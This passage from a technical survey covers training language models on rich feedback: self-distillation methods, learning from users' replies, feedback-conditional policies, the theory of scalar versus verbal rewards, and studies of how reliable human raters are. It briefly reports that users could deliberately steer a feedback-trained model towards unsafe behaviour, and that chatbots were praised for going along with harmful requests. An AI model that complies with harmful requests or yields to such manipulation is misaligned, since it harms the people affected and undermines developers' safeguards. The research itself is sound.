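In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with and without a solution in the teacher's prompt. The largest lasting gains came from a teacher in thinking mode and a student without it. After 100 training steps in that setup, students scored higher when the teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion. Transferring the benefits of thinking mode could therefore explain part of Kara and Ersoy's lead over GRPO, but not the difference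 between critiques and solutions, because they used the same setup for both.

Qiu and Agarwal also found that a model that can solve a problem may still miss mistakes in an answer to it. Given a solution, the 8-billion-parameter teacher recovered from 88.5% of students' errors, compared with 63.0% without one. But when asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged at most 25.5% of those containing an error. Explicit judgments like these may miss information in the token probabilities, but those probabilities did not consistently favour correct answers either. A self-teacher's accuracy is therefore a less reliable guide in this setting than it was in He and colleagues' programming tests.

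### Repairs to self-distillation

Most fixes limit where the self-teacher has influence. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) traces SDPO's late collapse partly to training on correct answers. If two correct answers explain the boiling point differently, there is no reason to make one resemble the other. The paper's method, SRPO (Sample-Routed Policy Optimization), uses GRPO for correct rollouts and SDPO for failed ones. It also gives tokens in failed rollouts less weight where the self-teacher is uncertain what should come next.

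The table shows the best average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on Hübotter and colleagues' five science and tool-use tasks within each training time:

| Method | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| SDPO | 64.8% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| SRPO | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.4% |

SDPO improved faster than GRPO at first but stopped improving after five hours, by which time GRPO had overtaken it. In Hübotter and colleagues' own runs with this model, SDPO was still slightly ahead at that point. The results of such comparisons evidently depend on how long training lasts and how well each baseline runs.

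*Self-Distilled RLVR* proposes a stricter division, in which the reward decides whether a token becomes more or less likely and the self-teacher decides only by how much. In the formula that *CEPO* gives for it, the weight of each token is

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\mathrm{sign}(A)\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $A$ is GRPO's advantage, and the method clips the weight to a limited range before using it. The penalty on "rises" would grow, but no token in a low-scoring answer would become more likely. This keeps the hidden solution from setting the direction of the update. It also gives up one of the main attractions of rich feedback, because if every rollout fails, $A$ is zero and the feedback has no effect.

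*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar tradeoff. GRPO concentrates on questions that the policy sometimes gets right, while SDPO treats all questions alike. The paper multiplies SDPO's loss for each question by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of its rollouts that succeed, and rescales the weights within each batch. Before rescaling, a question with four successes in eight gets 0.50, one with a single success gets 0.33, and one with none gets 0. The weighting raised average accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.8 for Olmo3. Ignoring questions with no successes loses little when successful attempts are the only feedback, but it would discard useful error messages and critiques where those are available.

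Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, instead change the target at each token. They treat strong disagreement between the student and the self-teacher as a sign that hidden information is distorting the prediction, and blend the two:

$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\alpha_t}\; \pi_{\text{student}}^{\,\alpha_t}$$

The value of $\alpha_t$ increases with the disagreement, up to a fixed limit. The method beat SDPO and GRPO on science questions by up to 4.2 points and kept the policy's answers more varied. Its accuracy also held steady on a different science benchmark, while SDPO's gradually declined.

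But a real mistake also causes strong disagreement. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and the invented probabilities from the first table, the target for "rises" is 5% instead of 1%, and its advantage goes from −3.0 to −1.4. The blend weakens the correction where the critique applies. This may be worthwhile when the self-teacher sees a full solution, but less so when it sees an accurate comment on the student's own answer.

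*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) separates correct from incorrect answers. It reweights the incorrect answers by comparing the self-teacher's predictions with and without parts of the feedback.

### Learning from users' replies

People often give chatbots feedback in their next message. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The paper's version of SDPO puts the complaint in the self-teacher's prompt, which lowers the probability of the unnecessary words without anyone having to supply a rating.

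They trained on about 50,000 replies from 14,000 real conversations in WildFeedback, a subset of the chat collection WildChat that researchers selected for signs of feedback. For comparison, they also used 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table shows scores before and after training:

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and code |
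|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO), WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most gains were modest, but the conversations were a difficult source because the users were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models in training. Imitating the logged answers reduced Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying them. Replies on an unrelated subject did little harm because they hardly changed the token probabilities. For example, when a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages for the words of the email were close to zero.

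The study shows that ordinary replies contain a usable training signal. It doesn't show that training on the words works better than training on a number, because Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test a scalar reward extracted from the same replies. Conversations that end after one answer provide no signal, which leaves out both satisfied users and those who gave up.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original after 50 replies. It also reversed its style when the preference changed. The language model that simulated the user also judged the comparisons, so this test was easier than satisfying a real person. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behavior, because the method does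 not distinguish helpful corrections from manipulation.

### Hints in a production model

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes self-distillation in a commercial coding agent. Composer's rollouts can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad tool call barely changes the final reward. If the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist, the developers insert a hint listing the available tools at that point in the conversation. The model with the hint acts as the teacher and the model without it as the student. A KL loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout.

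Choosing the turn in advance solves much of the credit assignment problem before self-distillation begins. A hint about tools also contains general information that the agent could have used, unlike the answer to a particular task. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication, but did not publish a comparison with a model trained without it. It describes the hints as constructed for training and does not attribute them to users.

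### Asking for an answer that earns praise

In SDPO, the prompt presents feedback as advice, so "you have air pressure backwards" makes "rises" less likely. A prompt can also present feedback as the reaction that the answer should get. The same words then make "rises" more likely, because that is the kind of answer people criticize in this way. The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues uses feedback as the expected reaction.

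Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the original model and $p(c \mid x, y)$ the probability that response $y$ receives feedback $c$. By Bayes' rule, the responses that lead to a particular piece of feedback have the distribution

$$P(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

To learn this distribution, Luo and colleagues collect responses with their feedback, put the feedback before the prompt, and train the model to predict the response. The objective is ordinary next-token prediction:

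$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

Bad responses are useful too, because they show the model what leads to criticism. After training, the user or developer puts praise $c^+$ before the prompt.

Suppose the original model explains the boiling point correctly 75% of the time and gets it backwards 25% of the time. Readers call the correct explanation "clear and correct" in 60% of cases and the wrong one in 10%. These numbers are invented. Asking for an answer that would be called clear and correct then gives the right explanation with probability

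$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.10} = 0.95$$

The paper's title promises learning "without scalar rewards", and the training never computes one. But as Luo and colleagues show, the ideal policy still maximizes a scalar, the log probability of the desired feedback, with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \log P(c^+ \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x, c^+)\big)$$

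The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals the distribution from Bayes' rule. In the example, the rewards are $\ln 0.60 = -0.51$ and $\ln 0.10 = -2.30$. Their difference of 1.79 multiplies the odds of a correct explanation by $e^{1.79} \approx 6$, from 3:1 to 18:1. The method adds a choice of scalar rewards, since "concise and correct" and "thorough and correct" define different rewards and one trained policy can respond to either.

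The feedback does not assign credit to individual words either. Training on a criticized response makes all its words more likely when that criticism is in the prompt, so the model has to learn from many examples which words led to the criticism.

After this offline stage, an online stage prompts the policy for praiseworthy answers, collects new feedback on them and trains the policy on the new pairs. In the ideal case, with the same praise every time, another round would multiply the odds by six again, to 108 to 1. Repeating the process has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model.

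Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the feedback and also supplied the numerical scores for GRPO:

| Training | Mathematics, five tests | General reasoning, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
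| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline and online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The method matched the best scalar methods but did not clearly beat them. Feedback quality made some difference. In a smaller setup, professional-style reviews gave 35.3% in mathematics, against 32.8% for casual comments like those ordinary users write. The pipeline also used more scalar information than the title suggests. During the offline stage, Luo and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect answer per problem and used GPT-5-nano's scores to select the praise.

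The policy learned to respond to feedback in its prompt. On one mathematics test, accuracy was 68.5% when the prompt asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when it asked for one that would be called incoherent. But requesting some kinds of praise harmed training. When the requested praise included concision, short answers received matching feedback, and training on those pairs made the next answers even shorter. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep the online stage stable.

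## What theory says richer feedback can gain

Theory makes a stronger case that rich feedback speeds up learning than that it expresses goals a scalar reward cannot. A scalar reward may be unable to express what people want, or the policy may learn slowly from it even if it expresses that perfectly. An ideal examiner's scores would have only the second problem, since they would rank every answer correctly but not show which sentence to fix.

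### When one number can express a goal

Much of reinforcement learning assumes Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where each outcome is a complete history of what the agent observed and did. For a language model, we can treat a prompt and its response as a history, and a policy as a gamble over responses. A score whose average ranks every gamble correctly exists if and only if the preferences meet four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

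- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.

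These four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, as it does when a reward model reads a complete response. A *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must scale the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give examples of goals that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the reward depends only on the agent's position and move. A similar goal for text is consistent spelling, either all British or all American. Suppose a response contains two words with variant spellings, and the reward for each word depends only on its own spelling. If the all-British and all-American responses both earn the highest possible total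 $m$, the two mixed responses together earn $2m$, because they contain the same four spellings. Neither can earn more than $m$, so both earn $m$, and the reward doesn't favor consistency. One score for the whole response can favor it, and can therefore express a goal that dense rewards cannot when each depends on a single piece of text.

### Goals that break the conditions

The majority cycles in Condorcet's paradox violate transitivity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that completeness rules out values that a person can't compare. For example, someone may be unable to say whether a kind answer or a frank one is better. If they still can't say after the kind answer is made slightly kinder, they weren't simply indifferent.

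In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for keeping separate rewards for separate objectives, partly because a weighted sum can never rank some compromises first, such as the earlier answer with middling scores for both accuracy and brevity. This objection doesn't apply to all scalar rewards, since a reward equal to the lower of the two scores would rank that answer first.

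Their example of strict priorities is harder to answer. Suppose a chatbot should never deceive users and should otherwise be as helpful as possible. An honest but useless answer is better than any gamble with even a tiny chance of deception, which violates continuity. A scalar reward with a large penalty for deception approximates this rule, but an agent maximizing it will still accept a small enough risk of deception in return for being more helpful. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change.

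Limits on averages can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a developer wants the most useful chatbot whose safety score averages at least 0. A cautious answer has usefulness 1 and safety 0, a bold answer has usefulness 3 and safety −1, and a refusal has usefulness 0 and safety 1. Always answering boldly fails to meet the limit, so the developer prefers always answering cautiously. But if half of each policy's responses are replaced with refusals, both policies meet the limit, and the developer prefers the bold one because it is more useful on average (1.5 against 0.5). Giving each response a fixed score can't reproduce this reversal, because mixing the same share of refusals into both policies doesn't change which has the higher average score.

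Bowling and colleagues reply that such objectives don't always fit their definition of a goal, so the dispute is partly about whether people's goals must meet the conditions. A scalar can represent one person's consistent judgments of whole responses, but it may not be able to represent the preferences of a divided group, limits on averages or values that can't be compared. Critiques don't help in these cases if training converts the critiques into one number. Abel and colleagues also distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task. They studied only the first use.

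### Recovering step rewards from totals

Whether a scalar teaches efficiently is a matter of how many attempts a good learning method needs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared learning from outcomes with learning from steps. In their main setting, an existing policy has produced $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each. Each attempt's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, but the learner sees only the total $R$. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the totals:

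$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

It then uses the fitted rewards in any algorithm that requires a reward at every step.

The result depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the old data represents what a new policy would do. Let $C_{\text{sa}}$ be the largest ratio of the new policy's chance of taking a given action in a given state to the old policy's chance. Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions at every step, the new one always takes the first, and the action doesn't affect the next state. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The same ratio for whole attempts of $H$ steps, $C_{\text{traj}}$, is $2^H$, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 steps.

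Researchers had expected learning from totals to depend on $C_{\text{traj}}$, but Jia and colleagues prove that $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enough. If totals lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward function is one of $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidates, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the error in a new policy's estimated average reward is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

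Learning from steps also depends on $C_{\text{sa}}$, so the two kinds of supervision are equally hard up to a polynomial factor in $H$.

The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same states. Suppose an agent reaches a midpoint by route A or B and leaves it by route C or D. If the totals are 5 for A–C, 3 for A–D and 4 for B–C, then the total for B–D must be $4 + 3 - 5 = 2$, although nobody has tried it. The fitted step rewards may still be wrong, because adding 1 to A and B and subtracting 1 from C and D leaves all three totals unchanged. These errors also cancel on B–D, so its predicted total is still correct.

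More generally, if the errors before a shared state varied between attempts, they would cause errors in the totals. So if the fit to the totals is good, these errors must be nearly constant across attempts at every state the old policy visited often. The new policy visits the remaining states at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the old one did, which limits the effect of errors there.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. This does not support using GRPO, which is not designed to recover step rewards.

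### What a polynomial factor costs

Polynomial factors can be large. All else equal, the error bound above requires 1,000 times as much data for attempts ten times as long, though this is an upper limit on what the method needs. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) found how many attempts are needed, up to logarithmic factors, when step rewards are between 0 and 1. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy from totals can take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, even with good coverage. Learning from step rewards takes fewer by a factor of $H$, so totals require about 100 times as many attempts for a task of 100 steps. This agrees with the linear growth in the data needed to find one bad sentence by averaging.

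An attempt with step labels has $H$ labels instead of one, so step labels reduce the number of attempts needed but leave the total number of labels about the same. Needing fewer attempts helps a lot when each one takes an agent hours, or when a person has to read the whole attempt anyway.

The equivalence is also uninformative about language models that write one token at a time. Each state is the entire text so far, so a text containing "falls" and one containing "rises" never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{sa}}$ essentially becomes $C_{\text{traj}}$ in this case. Outcome and step feedback are still equivalent in theory, but only because the guarantees for both are very weak. A reward model that generalizes between similar texts may do much better than these guarantees.

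The outcome must also be a sum of step rewards, which rules out all-or-nothing checks for mathematics and code. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such checks can take on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even with good coverage. Suppose each step has two options and only one is right. Each right option appears in half of random attempts, so coverage is good, but each added step halves the chance that an attempt passes, as in the earlier model of GRPO. With a label on every step, a single attempt would reveal the whole solution.

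Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a problem with only two steps, whose reward depends on $d$ parameters. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$ for a learner that sees only outcomes, but is about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for one that sees the reward for each step. The paper also proves that a learner free to explore can learn efficiently from outcomes alone, under suitable conditions on coverage and on the functions it can represent.

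### The claimed n/log n gap

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that verifiers judging whether an $n$-step chain of reasoning reaches the right answer would need on the order of $n/\ln n$ times as many training examples if they were trained on final answers instead of step labels. For 20 steps, that is 6.7 times as many. The claim assumes *chain non-redundancy*, meaning that some of the models producing the chains reach the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps. Most realistic sets of models would meet this condition.

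The thesis's own bounds do not support the ratio. For $T$ training examples and a constant $d$ that measures the difficulty of judging a step, they are

$$\text{error}_{\text{steps}} \le \frac{d\,n \ln(T/n)}{T}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{outcomes}} \ge \frac{d\,n \ln T}{T}$$

Dividing the second bound by the first cancels the factor of $n$ and leaves $\ln T / \ln(T/n)$. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, this is 1.35, not 6.7. The appendix uses a weaker lower bound for outcomes, which doesn't establish any advantage for step labels. It then gives a ratio of $T/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of examples, not steps.

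Guo also reports an experiment on mathematical solutions averaging 14.3 steps, in which outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels. This suggests that step labels help in training verifiers, but a result at a single average length can't show how the advantage grows with length, and a ratio of $n/3$ would fit equally well.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) describes a clearer advantage for learners that see the intermediate steps themselves instead of labels on them. If each step follows deterministically from the previous ones and the possible rules for producing steps are simple enough, the number of examples these learners need doesn't depend on the length of the chain. Without the intermediate steps, the number needed can grow in proportion to length. When the steps are random, as in text sampled from a language model, there is no general ratio between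 the number of examples needed with and without the steps at a given accuracy.

### Learning from words

Step labels are still numbers. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that chooses an action, such as a complete answer, and receives feedback in words but never sees its reward. A *hypothesis* is a full description of the problem that determines the reward and the feedback for every action. They make three assumptions:

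- The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the learner can work out any action's reward under any hypothesis.
- The learner can check how well a hypothesis fits a piece of feedback. This check gives a loss $\ell$ between 0, for a hypothesis that fits, and 1.
- The feedback is unbiased, so on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

They measure a problem's difficulty by its *transfer eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action could still surprise the learner. An action can surprise the learner if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on the earlier actions but disagree about this action's reward. More precisely, action $a$ can still surprise after $a_1, \dots, a_k$ if some hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ satisfy

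$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \eta'}\big[\ell(a_i, o, \eta)\big] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i) \Big) \le \epsilon^2 \quad \text{but} \quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| > \epsilon$$

The sum measures how much worse $\eta$ fits feedback $o$ generated under $\eta'$ than the best-fitting hypothesis does. The tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how large a difference must be to count. If feedback always reveals differences in reward, then by this measure learning from feedback is no harder than learning from the reward itself.

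Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action, and otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. Over $T$ tries, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action is at most on the order of

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{\text{TE}}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the effective number of distinct hypotheses and $\dim_{\text{TE}}$ is the transfer eluder dimension. The average loss per try shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many tries. If the loss $\ell$ is a squared error, it takes only four times as many.

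### Guessing a hidden sequence

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a hidden solution of $L$ steps, each chosen from $|\mathcal{S}|$ options. The table shows the most tries a systematic learner needs, including the successful one, when each step has ten options. The table adds two kinds of feedback to their example, a count of the correct steps and a judgment of every step.

| Feedback after each try | 4 steps | 10 steps | Transfer eluder dimension, at most on the order of |
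|---|---|---|---|
| Whether everything is right | 10,000 | 10 billion | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ |
| How many steps are right | 34 | 82 | |
| Where the first mistake is | 37 | 91 | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ |
| Whether each step is right | 10 | 10 | |
| The first mistake, corrected | 5 | 11 | $L$ |
| The full solution | 2 | 2 | Constant |

Learning from yes-or-no feedback is slow because the answer is nearly always no. If a task has four steps with ten options each, there are 10,000 possible sequences, and the first answer conveys only about 0.0015 bits on average, though a yes-or-no answer can convey up to one bit. If the feedback gives the position of the first mistake, the learner can solve one step at a time, with at most nine wrong guesses per step. If it also gives the correct option for that step, the learner doesn't have to find it by guessing.

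Jia and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this exponential gap. The number of correct steps is a single number for the whole attempt, but because it is a sum of step rewards, a learner can change one step at a time, see whether each new choice is better, and find the solution within 34 tries. The yes-or-no reward isn't such a sum, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Ren and Xie's result for all-or-nothing checks predicts the same exponential growth in tries. The largest difference in the table is therefore between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit, rather than between numerical and verbal feedback.

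Dense labels reduce the number of tries needed for long responses. Corrections in words have a different advantage, which grows with the number of options at each step. If each step of a four-step solution had 50,000 options, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, judging every step could take 50,000 tries, but correcting the first mistake each time would still take at most five. Marking "rises" wrong rules out one word, while "it should be 'falls'" rules out every word except "falls", including words the policy would almost never try.

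These gains depend on the assumptions holding. A critic that repeatedly says air pressure rises with altitude would violate the third assumption and lead the learner to rule out the truth. The theory also describes a learner that remembers every comment on one problem, and it doesn't guarantee that what a policy learns through weight updates will carry over to new problems. The transfer eluder dimension can also overstate difficulty. It can be infinite when feedback names the best action but reveals nothing else about the rewards, even though HELiX solves that problem in one step.

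A trained policy also starts far ahead of a learner that guesses at random. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it needs an average of 2.9 tries to complete a 10-step solution, so a pass/fail reward may be good enough. A 100-step solution takes an average of about 38,000 tries.

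## The cost and reliability of detailed human feedback

Xu and colleagues' guarantees for learning from language feedback hold only if the feedback is right on average. A person's critique can misdescribe the response, or it can describe the response correctly but misstate why the person disliked it. Misstated reasons matter for a method like RM-NLHF, which rewards a judge for giving the same reasons as people.

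### Why people think they chose

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people know why they make the choices they do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and people cited differences between the pairs that did not exist. In later experiments on *choice blindness*, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

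Wu repeated the test with preference labels for AI. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices on a separate page. On four trials per person, this page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps. One participant had picked an answer explaining why people link Venus with the Devil. The page showed the other answer, which only described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

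Participants saw one unfamiliar text on its own, so many may have forgotten which one they had picked. The result also doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since nobody swaps responses in ordinary annotation. But the result does make a fluent explanation weak evidence of what drove a choice. Justifications of swapped responses were as long as those of unswapped responses and took as long to write, so filtering by length or writing time wouldn't remove them.

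Raters' unreliable introspection does less damage to corrections of fact than to critiques used as evidence of taste. For example, "Air pressure falls with altitude" is a true and useful correction to an answer about boiling water, even if the rater actually disliked the answer for its remark about pasta.

Comparisons and ratings are also unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels aren't preferences at all, because people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured reliability as the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves. For one person's ratings of text, this share was $\rho = 0.24$. The average of $k$ raters has reliability

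$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

which gives 0.56 for four raters and 0.74 for nine. A developer can average nine ratings but not nine critiques. RLBFF kept only the points that annotators agreed on, at the cost of discarding most of them.

Developers may not notice noise in preference labels. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping half the labels, which leaves no information about preferences, raised the correlation between the model's scores and response length from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39.

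### What raters overlook

People miss many errors even when their only task is to check for them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to check single sentences from Google's Gemini models using online research. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, while an AI system with a search engine reached 87.7%.

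Code is hard to check, even for experienced programmers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques. The contractors made fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

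McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the response alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" responses. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only responses that CriticGPT had flagged, but they show that the first annotators missed some faults.

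Style can also sway people's judgments. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with individual annotations about equally often whether they came from a person or an AI system. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the person's. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure.

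### Feedback in real conversations

Users' replies are plentiful and cost developers almost nothing to collect. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% were new attempts at a request that included some feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% were praise. Much of this feedback expresses one person's wishes. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe may then say it should be vegan, which doesn't mean the first recipe was wrong.

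In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model classified 47.9% of complaints and corrections as applicable to anyone asking the same question. If that share held for WildChat, about one user message in eight would contain such feedback, and fewer would include directions for fixing the problem.

Feedback that users give during conversations is difficult to find automatically. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 109 conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, a collection where people compare chatbots, many users praised the chatbots for going along with harmful requests.

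Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or with the complaint in view, and two older 7-billion-parameter models learned to imitate the results. The table shows their scores after training on WildChat:

| Model and benchmark | Rewritten from the request alone | Rewritten with the complaint |
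|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and hurt on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when the request is already precise. The results also depend on the scoring method. In direct comparisons on LMSYS, a reward model given only the original request preferred the complaint-based rewrite 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint.

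Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such evaluations hide the value of feedback. They planted errors, such as reversed causes and effects, in good answers and had two models revise them. When shown a correction, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without one. Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with a correction and 42.7% without. On complaints from real users, the corresponding rates were 89% and 70% for Gemini and 53% and 26% for Qwen.

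The researchers then selected cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the user's complaint. A stronger judge that hadn't seen the complaint preferred this revision in just 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. But a language model had decided which complaints were fixed, and on real conversations its decisions agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On planted errors, the kappa was 0.81 and the judge did better, choosing the fixed answer in 55% and 81% of cases. Judges seem to miss real improvements, but how often they do so in ordinary conversations is uncertain. The study tested only revisions and did not train any models.

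Jin and colleagues did train on such revisions, pairing each one with the original answer for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 20.9% to 35.2%. Training on answers rewritten without the user's feedback gave 34.7%, so the feedback added only 0.5 percentage points. It helped more with adapting to individual users. When the models had a summary of each user's past preferences, the one trained with feedback won 62.5% of comparisons on personalization, against 54.6% for the one trained without it.

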